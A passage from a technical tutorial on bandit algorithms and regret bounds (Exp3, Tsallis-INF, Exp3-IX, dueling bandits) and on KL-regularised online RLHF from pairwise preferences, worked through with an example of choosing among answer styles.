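$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NT}{2},\qquad\text{which is }\sqrt{2TN\ln N}\text{ at }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{NT}}.$$

With ten styles and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0068 and the bound is about 679. If the provider doesn't know T, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that lowering η over time gives a bound of 2√(TN ln N), or about 960.

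### What the missing ratings cost

Under full information, with all ten options rated, the bound was 107, so Exp3's bound is 6.3 times as large. In general the ratio is 2√N. The √N comes from the missing ratings, and the 2 comes from replacing Hoeffding's lemma with a looser inequality. Exp3 therefore needs 4N times as many rounds as Hedge to guarantee the same regret per round, which means 400,000 rounds to match Hedge's guarantee after 10,000.

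A long list of styles now raises the regret bound much more. With 1,000 styles and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound is 186, while Exp3's is about 11,750. Regret cannot exceed 10,000 in that many rounds, so the Exp3 bound guarantees nothing useful. Exp3's bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 1.4 million rounds.

Some of this regret is unavoidable. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for any learner there are stationary random ratings that force an expected regret of at least √(NT)/20. Suppose nine of the ten styles satisfy users half the time and the other does so slightly more often. In 10,000 rounds, the provider can't show every style more than 1,000 times. After 1,000 ratings, a style's observed success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.016. An advantage of √(N/T), here about 0.032, is only two standard deviations, so the provider can easily miss it. Never choosing the better style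 would lead to an expected regret of about 316 over the 10,000 rounds. With full information, every style would have 10,000 ratings, and the same advantage would be more than six standard deviations.

The constant 1/20 is small, so the proven minimum in this example is only about 16. But the lower bound has the right dependence on N and T, and a gap of order √(ln N) remains between it and Exp3's bound.

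### Removing the logarithm

Audibert and Bubeck closed that gap in 2009 by changing how the algorithm turns estimated losses into probabilities. In follow-the-regularised-leader terms, they replaced Shannon entropy with a Tsallis entropy, one of a family of regularisers with a power α between 0 and 1. Shannon entropy is the limit at α = 1, and the useful choice here is α = ½, which gives ψ(p) = −2Σ√p(i).

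To see what changes, measure the regulariser's curvature at the current odds, instead of with one norm for the whole set. For estimates that are never negative, one round then adds at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i\frac{\hat\ell_t(i)^2}{\psi''(p_t(i))}$$

to the regret bound, where ψ″ is the second derivative in the direction of option i.

| | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|
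| Curvature ψ″ | 1/p | 1/(2p^{3/2}) |
| Expected cost of a round | (η/2) Σ ℓ² ≤ ηN/2 | η Σ √p ℓ² ≤ η√N |
| Range of ψ | ln N | 2(√N − 1) |
| Tuned bound | √(2TN ln N) | 2√(2NT) |

Tsallis entropy has greater curvature at small probabilities than Shannon entropy. This reduces each round's contribution to the regret bound from order N to order √N, because the square roots of N probabilities add up to at most √N. The range of the regulariser grows from ln N to order √N. Over T rounds, the regret bound scales with the square root of T × range × contribution per round, which is √(TN ln N) for Shannon entropy and √(TN) for Tsallis entropy.

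For a short list of styles, this improvement is only theoretical. With ten styles, the Tsallis bound in the table is 894, worse than Exp3's 679. It becomes better only above about 55 styles, and with 1,000 styles it is 24% lower than Exp3's. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) cites a sharper bound for known T, which has a leading constant of √2 and comes to 447 in the example. That bound relies on a less noisy loss estimate, which subtracts ½ from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adds ½ back.

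The more important difference lies in how the odds respond to bad ratings. Exp3's odds fall exponentially with a style's estimated total loss $\hat L(i)$. With Tsallis entropy, they fall as an inverse square:

$$p(i)=\frac{1}{\eta^2\,(\hat L(i)-x)^2},$$

where the learner computes the number x that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hence "INF" in the algorithm's name, for "implicitly normalised forecaster". A few steps of Newton's method find x.

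### One algorithm for stable and hostile ratings

If users' tastes are stable and each rating is an independent draw, a provider can get regret much lower than √T. Algorithms built for this stationary case have regret of order Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the gap between style i's average loss and the best style's, and the sum is over the inferior styles. UCB1, for example, picks the style with the most favourable plausible average given its ratings so far. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that such an algorithm can have linear regret on certain fixed sequences of losses. The provider doesn't know in advance which kind of ratings it will get.

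To get around this, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) proposed assuming that the ratings are stationary, testing that assumption throughout, and switching permanently to an adversarial algorithm if it fails. Seldin and Slivkins (2014) started from the adversarial algorithm Exp3 and modified it to do better on stationary data. Both approaches have extra logarithmic factors in at least one of their regret bounds.

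Zimmert and Seldin showed that Tsallis-INF needs no test and no added exploration. With α = ½ and η proportional to 1/√t, its regret is at most 4√(NT) + 1 on any losses and of order Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ on stationary ones. The inverse square makes the stationary bound plausible. By round t, the total loss of a style with gap Δ is about Δt higher than the best style's, and η² is about 1/t, so the style's probability is of order 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds it is therefore shown about (ln T)/Δ² times, and each showing adds Δ to the regret. Showing inferior styles much less often would risk settling on the wrong one.

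The proof uses what Zimmert and Seldin call the self-bounding property of regret. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a short version. Let R be the regret and $q_t(i)$ the expected probability of style i in round t.

1. **Bound the regret by the odds of the inferior styles.** For a constant c (16 in Lee and Orabona's version),

$$R\le c\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\frac{q_t(i)}{t}}.$$

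The sum leaves out the best style i* because subtracting the same number from all the estimates in a round doesn't change the algorithm's choices, and a suitable number makes the best style's contribution small whenever the provider already favours it. On arbitrary losses, the roots add up to at most √(N − 1) in each round, which gives a bound of order √(NT).

2. **Write the regret in terms of the same odds.** With stationary ratings, showing style i costs Δᵢ on average, so

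$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Delta_i\,q_t(i).$$

3. **Subtract.** Since R = 2R − R, use the inequality for 2R and the equation for R:

$$R\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Big(2c\sqrt{\frac{q_t(i)}{t}}-\Delta_i\,q_t(i)\Big).$$

4. **Maximise each term separately.** An expression of the form a√q − bq is never more than a²/4b. Each term is therefore at most c²/(Δᵢt), whatever the algorithm's actual odds were.

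5. **Add up the rounds.** The sum of 1/t is at most 1 + ln T, so R ≤ c² Σ (1 + ln T)/Δᵢ.

Regret of order √T would require the provider to keep showing inferior styles fairly often. Step 2 would then make the regret larger than step 1 allows.

The logarithmic bound takes a long time to become useful. Suppose nine of the ten styles are each 0.1 worse than the best. Zimmert and Seldin's two bounds for the simple importance-weighted estimate are then as follows.

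| Rounds | Bound for any losses | Bound for stationary losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,266 | 4,454 |
| 1 million | 12,650 | 6,130 |
| 100 million | 126,492 | 7,806 |

Both bounds hold for stationary ratings, so regret is at most the smaller of the two. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with average losses near ½, Tsallis-INF did clearly better than UCB1 and Exp3 and slightly worse than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data.

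### What the self-bounding argument requires

The logarithmic bound mainly requires a gap between the best style and the others. If the second-best style is worse by only 0.001, its term in the bound is of order 1,000 ln T, and √(NT) remains the better guarantee for any realistic number of rounds. Zimmert and Seldin also had to assume a unique best style, because they could remove only one style from the sum in step 1. A second style with Δ = 0 would stay in the sum, and step 3 would have nothing to subtract for it. They suspected that only their proof needed this assumption, and Ito confirmed this in 2021.

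The equation in step 2 still holds when the average losses change over time, as long as the gaps between them stay the same. For example, users may grade every style more harshly by the same amount on Mondays, after a price rise, or in response to earlier answers. Zimmert and Seldin built such an environment, where UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret and Tsallis-INF had logarithmic regret. The argument also works if the equation fails by a bounded amount, so it covers a limited number of corrupted ratings.

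The same analysis can cover preference feedback. Two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose one of the two answers, and the copy whose answer the rater rejects receives a loss of 1. A style's chance of winning depends on what the other copy shows, so each copy faces an adaptive opponent. An algorithm built for stationary losses has no guarantee here, but Tsallis-INF does. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) prove that the pair's regret is half the sum of the copies' regrets. They obtain regret of order √(NT) for arbitrary preferences. If preferences are fixed and some style beats each of the others more than half the time, the regret is logarithmic.

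### Bad runs behind a good average

The bounds for Exp3 and Tsallis-INF limit regret averaged over the algorithm's random draws, but a provider deploys its system once, and the regret of a single run can exceed the bound. For example, if 19 runs in 20 have a regret of 450 and the other has 5,000, the average is about 678, which is within Exp3's bound of 679.

The average can also mislead in another way when the adversary is adaptive. The bounds are on the pseudo-regret, which compares the provider's expected total loss with that of each fixed style. Suppose there are two styles, and the provider's first draw, at even odds, decides which of them users will hate from then on. Each style's expected total loss is about T/2. A provider that keeps choosing at even odds also loses about T/2, so its pseudo-regret is roughly zero. Yet in every run one style has almost no loss, and the provider's regret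 against it is about T/2. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) shows that the largest expected regret over comparators is at most the expected largest regret, so a bound on the former doesn't limit the latter. With an oblivious adversary, the best style is the same in every run, so the two are equal.

Exp3 itself can't guarantee low regret with high probability because its estimates vary too much. Mixing in a little uniform exploration doesn't fix this. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi calculate that if the exploration is rare enough not to raise the regret, the variance of an estimated total can still be of order T^{3/2}. For T = 10,000, that is a standard deviation of about 1,000, ten times √T.

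Exp3.P combines forced exploration with a deliberate bias. It works with rewards and adds a bonus of β/p to every option's estimated reward in every round, so options it seldom tries get a larger bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, no option's true total reward then exceeds its estimated total by more than ln(N/δ)/β. In the example, the algorithm spends about 5% of rounds on a style drawn at random. In *Explore no more*, Neu (2015) objects that forced exploration makes regret grow at a steady rate even after the algorithm has found the good options.

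Neu's Exp3-IX drops the forced exploration and changes only the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(i)=\frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)+\gamma}\quad\text{if } I_t=i,\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

"IX" stands for implicit exploration, which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". Estimates can no longer exceed 1/γ. With Neu's tuning for ten styles and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.0034. A style with a loss of 1 and a probability of 0.001 gets an estimate of 228 when it appears, instead of 1,000. With a probability of 0.5, the estimate falls only from 2 to 1.99.

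The high-probability bound follows from an inequality for the exponential of the estimate. Because losses are at most 1,

$$\tilde\ell_t(i)\le\frac{1}{2\gamma}\ln\!\big(1+2\gamma\,\hat\ell_t(i)\big),$$

and so the average of $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell_t(i)}$ is at most $1+2\gamma\ell_t(i)$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell_t(i)}$. Multiplying over the rounds, the exponential of 2γ times the total overestimate has an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality it is then unlikely to be large. With probability at least 1 − δ, no style's estimated total exceeds its true total by more than ln(N/δ)/(2γ). The best style can't look much worse than it is, however rarely the provider shows it.

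The bias adds at most γNT to the regret bound. With γ = η/2, this equals the variance term in Exp3's bound, and the leading term of Neu's bound is twice that of Exp3. In the example, with a tuning that doesn't depend on the confidence level, the regret bound that holds with 95% probability is about 2,448 for Exp3-IX and about 3,096 for Exp3.P. Both bounds hold against adaptive adversaries.

A provider can't have both this protection and the best possible rate on stationary ratings. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) proves that no algorithm with O(ln T) pseudo-regret on stationary losses can guarantee expected regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries, even up to logarithmic factors. Tsallis-INF doesn't contradict this theorem because its adversarial guarantee covers only pseudo-regret. The stronger guarantee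 requires only a slightly worse stationary rate, since Bubeck and Slivkins had already achieved it with a rate of (ln T)².

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhang (2026), in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret…*, adds a third kind of adaptation to Tsallis-INF. The regret bound depends on the best style's total loss L* instead of on T, as AdaHedge's does under full information, so it is smaller when one style nearly always succeeds. Earlier bandit bounds of this type had an extra logarithmic factor. Zhang's algorithm has regret of order √(NL*) + N on arbitrary losses, without knowing L* or T, and still has logarithmic regret on stationary losses with a unique best option. If the best of ten styles fails in 1% of 10,000 rounds, √(NL*) is about 32, while √(NT) is about 316.

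The obstacle was the per-round term Σ√p ℓ². If the only style with a loss is one shown with small probability p, the learner's expected loss is p but this term is √p, which is many times larger. Zhang therefore lowers the probabilities of rare styles before sampling, in some cases to zero, and adds an offset like Neu's to the estimate's denominator. The learning rate depends on the losses observed so far, so it stays high on an easy sequence.

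Other recent work extends the two-regime guarantee to harder settings. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) covers ratings that arrive some rounds after the answer. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* covers learners that choose a combination of items, but its stationary guarantee assumes independent draws and excludes corrupted feedback. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) considers several agents that see different losses and exchange messages over a network. It uses a mixture of Shannon and Tsallis entropy to obtain the optimal adversarial rate up to logarithmic factors. On stationary losses, its regret grows with the square of a logarithm, and the best possible stationary rate for this distributed problem is still unknown.

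## A language model updated from pairwise preferences under a KL penalty

So far the provider has chosen among N styles and received a loss for the one it showed. In online RLHF, it has a language model that could give any of a vast number of answers, and raters who say which of two answers is better. Theorists treat this as a contextual bandit, which is a bandit problem where the learner sees some information before it chooses. In each round:

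1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. The provider samples two answers, a and a′, from one or two versions of its model.
3. A rater picks the better answer.
4. The provider updates the model.

Most of the theory describes step 3 with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r(x, a) and sets the probability that a beats a′ to

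$$\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,a')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,a')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and the comparisons are noisy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the best possible answer beats the worst possible one only 73% of the time.

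### The penalised objective and its solution

The provider wants answers with high rewards, but it also wants the model to stay close to the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before RLHF. It therefore maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,r(x,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

According to *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), nearly all RLHF work on language models uses this objective. One reason is to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of abilities the model had before RLHF.

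To find the best policy, fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Substitute this for the reward in J, and the reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π\* is the unique optimum, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly β KL(π‖π\*).

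### Where the likeness to Hedge ends

The formula for π\* is an exponential-weights formula with the reference policy as the starting odds. Hedge uses an option's total reward in the exponent, while π\* uses the reward of a single answer. After t rounds, Hedge with learning rate η therefore has the same odds as a penalised optimum with β = 1/(ηt). In the example with ten styles and 10,000 rounds, η was 0.043, so Hedge's final odds correspond to a β of about 0.0023.

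Hedge's penalty thus weakens as ratings accumulate. With a fixed β, more ratings make the estimate of r more accurate but don't weaken the penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio π\*(a)/π_ref(a) lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). If the reference policy never gives some answer, the optimal policy never gives it either, however much raters would like it.

A developer could instead make the latest model the new reference after every update. The exponents would then add up from round to round, and the procedure would be mirror descent, which is the same as Hedge here. The algorithms below that have logarithmic bounds keep the original reference.

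The table shows the effect of a fixed β in a made-up case. The reference policy uses ten styles equally often. Nine styles have a reward of 0.5 and the best has 0.6.

| β | Share of the best style under π\* | Ordinary regret of π\* over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 768 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 549 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 57 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.4 |

With β = 0.1, a provider that has learned the rewards perfectly still shows an inferior style more than three times out of four.

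### Logarithmic regret against the penalised optimum

Zhao and colleagues measure regret by the same objective that the provider maximises:

$$R_T^{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

Their algorithm is called KL-UCB, after the "upper confidence bound" methods for stationary bandits. In each round, the provider

1. samples one answer from its current policy and receives that answer's reward plus random noise;
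2. fits a reward function to all the data so far by least squares;
3. adds a bonus to the fitted reward of each answer, which is larger the more the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about that answer;
4. makes the next policy proportional to π_ref(a|x) e^(R̂(x,a)/β), where R̂ is the fitted reward plus the bonus.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

$$\frac{d}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta}.$$

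Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions that the provider considers possible, and d is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often earlier data can fail to predict new data. Earlier analyses of this problem gave regret bounds of order √T.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function never changes, that the provider's list 𝓡 contains it, and that the noise averages zero. These assumptions exclude drifting tastes, falsified votes, raters who misreport, and users whose tastes respond to the product. The theorem also assumes that feedback is a number rather than a comparison. Zhao and colleagues say known techniques would extend the result to preferences, but they don't carry out the extension.

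### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose the provider's reward estimate for answer a is off by e(a). Its policy is then proportional to π\*(a) e^(e(a)/β), and it loses β KL(π‖π\*). When the errors are small compared with β, that KL divergence is about half the variance of e/β over the answers, so the loss is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

Doubling the errors quadruples the loss. But in an ordinary bandit problem, overestimating an inferior style by ε can lead the provider to choose it and lose up to ε. After t ratings, the typical error in an estimate is of order 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 200, while the sum of the squares, 1/t, is about 10. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like ln T.

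The earlier analyses don't show this because they drop the KL terms partway through the proof, which leaves a sum of errors instead of a sum of squared errors.

The squared errors also have to shrink, which is the purpose of the bonus. The exact expression for the loss involves errors on answers from a policy between the optimum and the current one, and the provider has no data from that policy. With high probability, the bonus keeps the estimated rewards from ever falling below the true ones. Zhao and colleagues show that the current policy can then replace the in-between policy in the bound. The errors that add most to the loss are then on answers the provider is already collecting data about.

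### Why the √T lower bound still stands

In the hard case for ordinary regret, one of ten styles is better by about 0.032. A provider that doesn't detect this and keeps showing all styles equally often has an ordinary regret of about 285 over 10,000 rounds.

With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 and equal reference odds, the penalised optimum shows the better style 10.6% of the time instead of 10%. A provider that ignores every rating has a total KL-regularised regret of about 0.9. Finding the better style is as hard as before, but it barely lowers this regret.

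For a plain list of N options with numerical rewards, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out where the change from √T to ln T happens. Apart from other logarithmic factors:

- If β is above √(N/T), a version of KL-UCB has regret of order (N/β) ln²T, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order (N/β) ln T.
- If β is below √(N/T), the best possible regret is of order √(NT), whatever the exact value of β.

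In the example, the threshold is 0.032, which is also the gap in the hard case. With a weaker penalty, the provider essentially faces an ordinary bandit problem. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret.

### Converting to ordinary regret

A bound on KL-regularised regret does imply one on ordinary regret. Let a\* be the best answer to a prompt. A policy that always gives a\* has a KL divergence of ln(1/π_ref(a\*)) from the reference, and π\* scores at least as well as this policy on the penalised objective. Since the penalty can only lower the current policy's score,

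$$r(a^*)-\sum_a\pi_t(a)\,r(a)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)+\beta\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

Ordinary regret over T rounds is therefore at most

$$R_T^{\mathrm{KL}}+\beta\,T\ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

With equal reference odds over N styles, the logarithm is ln N. If the KL-regularised regret is at most A/β, the best choice is β = √(A/(T ln N)). Ordinary regret is then at most 2√(AT ln N), a bound that again grows as √T. With the bound of Ji and colleagues, A is about N times logarithmic factors, so apart from those factors the result is of the same order as Exp3's bound. For ten styles and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of T, β would be about 0.02.

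This is the trade-off from Hedge in another form. Setting η = 1/(βT) in Hedge's bound, ln N/η + ηT/8, gives βT ln N + 1/(8β).

The conversion is much weaker for whole answers from a language model. Suppose the best answer is 200 tokens (word fragments) long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of ½. The logarithm is then about 139, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is useless unless β is below about 0.007. The bound improves if many answers are nearly as good, because the provider can then compare itself with a policy that spreads over all of them, and the logarithm depends on their combined probability under the reference.

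### Whether the bonus is necessary

For a language model, KL-UCB's bonus would require comparing all the reward functions that still fit the data, which is rarely feasible. Wu and colleagues do without it. Their greedy algorithm samples one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It then fits Bradley-Terry rewards by maximum likelihood and treats them as correct when it computes the next policy. The regret is of order

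$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta},$$

which is still logarithmic in T. The bounded ratio between π\* and the reference makes this possible. If an answer matters under any possible optimum, the reference policy gives it at least e^(−1/β) times as often, so ordinary sampling eventually covers it.

The drawback is the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02. A provider that cares about ordinary regret can't compensate by shrinking β. With β = 2/ln T, for instance, the factor is √T, but the penalty term in the conversion is still of order T/ln T, so the average regret per round falls only as fast as 1/ln T.

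This exponential dependence may be real rather than an artifact of the proof. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Xie and colleagues that an algorithm exploring only through the model's own randomness can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. Raters will almost never see the best answer if the current model almost never gives it.

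*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) avoids the exponential factor by choosing the first answer greedily. The method's regret is of order (ln T)²/β or √T, whichever is smaller. But it still needs exploration, because the second answer comes from a separate exploration policy that the theorem assumes covers the possible answers well.

Other researchers keep a bonus but reduce the computation it needs so that it can be used with language models. A common version favours reward functions with a high penalised optimum, max J, in the hope that they will assign high rewards to unexplored answers. Li and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty this has no effect on the policy. Because max J = β ln Z, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer raises max J by that constant, but changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the policy.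 The whole bonus can therefore be obtained by adding a constant during fitting. Under several other penalties the bonus does affect the policy, but pushes it towards answers that the reference already gives often.

Their replacement favours answers that are rare under the reference policy. Rarity is only a rough proxy for uncertainty, since an answer can be rare because it is nonsense. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) takes a third approach, extending the explicit uncertainty bonus to penalties other than KL. It draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy.

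Greedy learning looks better still if the provider only wants to know which answer is best. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures the reward lost by taking the top-ranked answer under the fitted rewards. If every reward function under consideration has a best answer that beats the others by a fixed margin, the total loss on this measure stays bounded however long the greedy algorithm runs. The measure excludes losses from the answers users saw, which the algorithm keeps sampling from a randomised policy that gives inferior answers some probability even after the ranking is right.

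### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose raters prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to friendly, and friendly to brief, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can fit this, because brief answers would need a higher reward than detailed ones, detailed than friendly, and friendly than brief.

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound for such cases. They start from P(a, a′), the probability that a beats a′, and set up a game between two policies:

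$$J(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E\big[P(a,a')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first player chooses a policy to maximize J, and the second chooses one to minimize it. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. Both players use the same policy there, so the value of the game is ½. The equilibrium policy is proportional to π_ref(a) e^(w(a)/β), where w(a) is the probability that a beats an answer drawn from the equilibrium policy. In the three-way cycle, if π_ref gives each style equal probability, the equilibrium policy uses each a third of the time.

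The regret in a round is how far the learned policy falls below ½ against its most damaging opponent. The greedy algorithm again achieves regret logarithmic in T, with the factor e^(1/β). According to Wu and colleagues, the best earlier result for general preferences implied √T regret. Raters' preferences may be cyclic here, but they must stay the same from round to round.

### Preferences that an adversary sets

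*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) drops both that requirement and the KL penalty. It studies a dueling bandit with N options, in which an oblivious adversary sets a separate table of win probabilities for each round.

The first difficulty is choosing a comparator. A Condorcet winner beats each of the other options more than half the time. No such winner exists when the preferences form a cycle, and requiring the same winner in every round would limit how much the adversary can change the preferences. Saha and colleagues use the Borda winner, which always exists. An option's Borda score is its chance of beating another option picked at random, and the Borda winner is the option with the highest total score.

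The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ. Suppose brief answers beat detailed answers 51% of the time and friendly answers 51% of the time, while detailed answers beat friendly ones 90% of the time. The brief style is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 0.51. The detailed style is the Borda winner, with a score of about 0.70, the average of its 49% win rate against the brief style and its 90% win rate against the friendly style.

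Under a Bradley-Terry model with distinct rewards, the option with the highest reward beats each other option more than half the time and also has the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against the others. If developers fit the model to many comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda score even if preferences don't follow the model. This is because the maximum-likelihood fit matches each option's predicted average win rate to its observed one, and options with higher fitted rewards have higher predicted win rates.

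Regret in a round is the Borda winner's score minus the average score of the two options shown. The Dueling-EXP3 algorithm draws both options independently from the same distribution q, with some forced exploration. When option i wins against option j, it credits i with 1/(N q(i) q(j)). This estimate is unbiased, but it divides by two probabilities. The step that cancelled the one large factor in Exp3's bound cancels only 1/q(i) here, so the algorithm must keep 1/q(j) under control by showing every option fairly often, including bad ones.

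The resulting bound on expected regret is 6(N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For N = 10 and T = 10,000, it is about 7,900, which is almost no guarantee. The bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 5 million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, N^(1/3) T^(2/3) is 1,000 for the original N and T, while √(NT) is 316.

Saha and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order N^(1/3) T^(2/3). In their hard case:

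- Half the options are good and half are bad. Options in the same half tie, and a good option beats a bad one 90% of the time.
- One good option is special and beats the bad ones slightly more often, with probability 0.9 + ε.

The special option is the Borda winner, but comparing two good options gives no information about which one it is. The learner has to pair good options with bad ones, and each such round adds about 0.2 to its regret. It needs on the order of N/ε² of these rounds. If it gives up, it adds regret of order ε in each remaining round, or about εT in total. The regret from searching and the regret from giving up are equal at ε = (N/T)^(1/3). In the example, ε is then 0.1 and both are about 1,000, ignoring constants. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner would learn about good options by playing them, which adds little regret.

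The slower rate comes from the Borda benchmark, not from adversarial preferences in general. Saha and Gaillard measure regret by how often a fixed option would have beaten the two options the learner showed, and their pair of bandit algorithms has regret of order √(NT). In the hard case above, a learner that shows only good options has no regret on this measure, because the special option only ties with them, so the learner doesn't need to find out which one is special.

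Each benchmark has a drawback for the provider. The Borda winner depends on which other styles are on the list, so adding a few terrible ones can change it. The head-to-head benchmark depends on which styles the provider happened to show.

### Which results have been tested

Saha, Koren and Mansour prove their bounds and report no experiments. Zhao and colleagues report none in their main text, but they note that models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially under a KL penalty with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. These results fit a logarithmic bound, although the models had already learned a great deal before RLHF, and the figures don't measure regret.

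Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible answers, with and without a bonus. The regret curves were similar, though slightly higher for the greedy algorithm. The simulations used β = 1, which makes the factor e^(1/β) only 2.7. They are therefore weak evidence about small β, where the greedy algorithm's bound is much worse.

Kang reused that setting with β between ⅓ and 1. Over 50 runs of 200 rounds, the fitted rewards nearly always ranked the right answer first well before round 100. The test case was favourable, though, because Kang's program generated random problems until the best answer led by at least 0.2 for every prompt, which happened on the 47th. The program could also fit a reward function that rates all answers equally, which the theorem's margin condition rules out. Saha and Gaillard also compared their method with earlier dueling-bandit algorithms in experiments.

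Li and colleagues tested their bonus on actual language models. They report that it generally produced better-aligned models than sampling without a bonus, and that their best variant beat several earlier bonuses. These results support the bonus as a training method, but they don't test a regret bound. Computing regret requires the true reward of every answer, which researchers set themselves in a simulation but a provider with real users doesn't know.

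## Preferences that change over time

Suppose the provider has two styles and runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds. Users prefer brief answers in the first 5,000 rounds, so the brief style has loss 0 and the detailed style has loss 1. After that, the losses are reversed. Hedge soon shifts most of its weight to the brief style and loses only about 30 in the first half. By the end of that half, the detailed style's weight is about 10⁻⁵¹ times the brief style's. The ratio recovers only as fast as it fell, so the weights are not equal again until after round 10,000. Hedge loses about 4,971 in the second half.

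Its total loss is 5,000.5. Each fixed style loses 5,000, so the external regret is 0.5, well within Hedge's bound of 59. But a provider that switched styles once, at the right moment, would have lost nothing. Raising η leaves the total at about 5,000.5, because Hedge learns faster in the first half but has more to undo in the second.

The cause is the fixed benchmark in Hedge's guarantee. Dynamic regret replaces it with a sequence of options $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may change every round:

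$$R_T(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t).$$

In the example, Hedge's dynamic regret against the sequence that switches once is 5,000.5.

### Why change needs a limit

No learner can have sublinear dynamic regret on every sequence. If one of N styles is chosen uniformly at random to be the good one in each round, and every other style has a loss of 1, any learner's expected loss over T rounds is (1 − 1/N)T. Always picking the good style would give zero loss, so the learner's expected dynamic regret is also (1 − 1/N)T, and on at least one sequence its regret must be at least that large. With ten styles and 10,000 rounds, that is a dynamic regret of 9,000.

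Every guarantee therefore depends on some measure of how much changes. Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, use three:

- The number of stretches S over which the comparator stays the same, which is one more than the number of switches. Regret against such a comparator is called switching regret.
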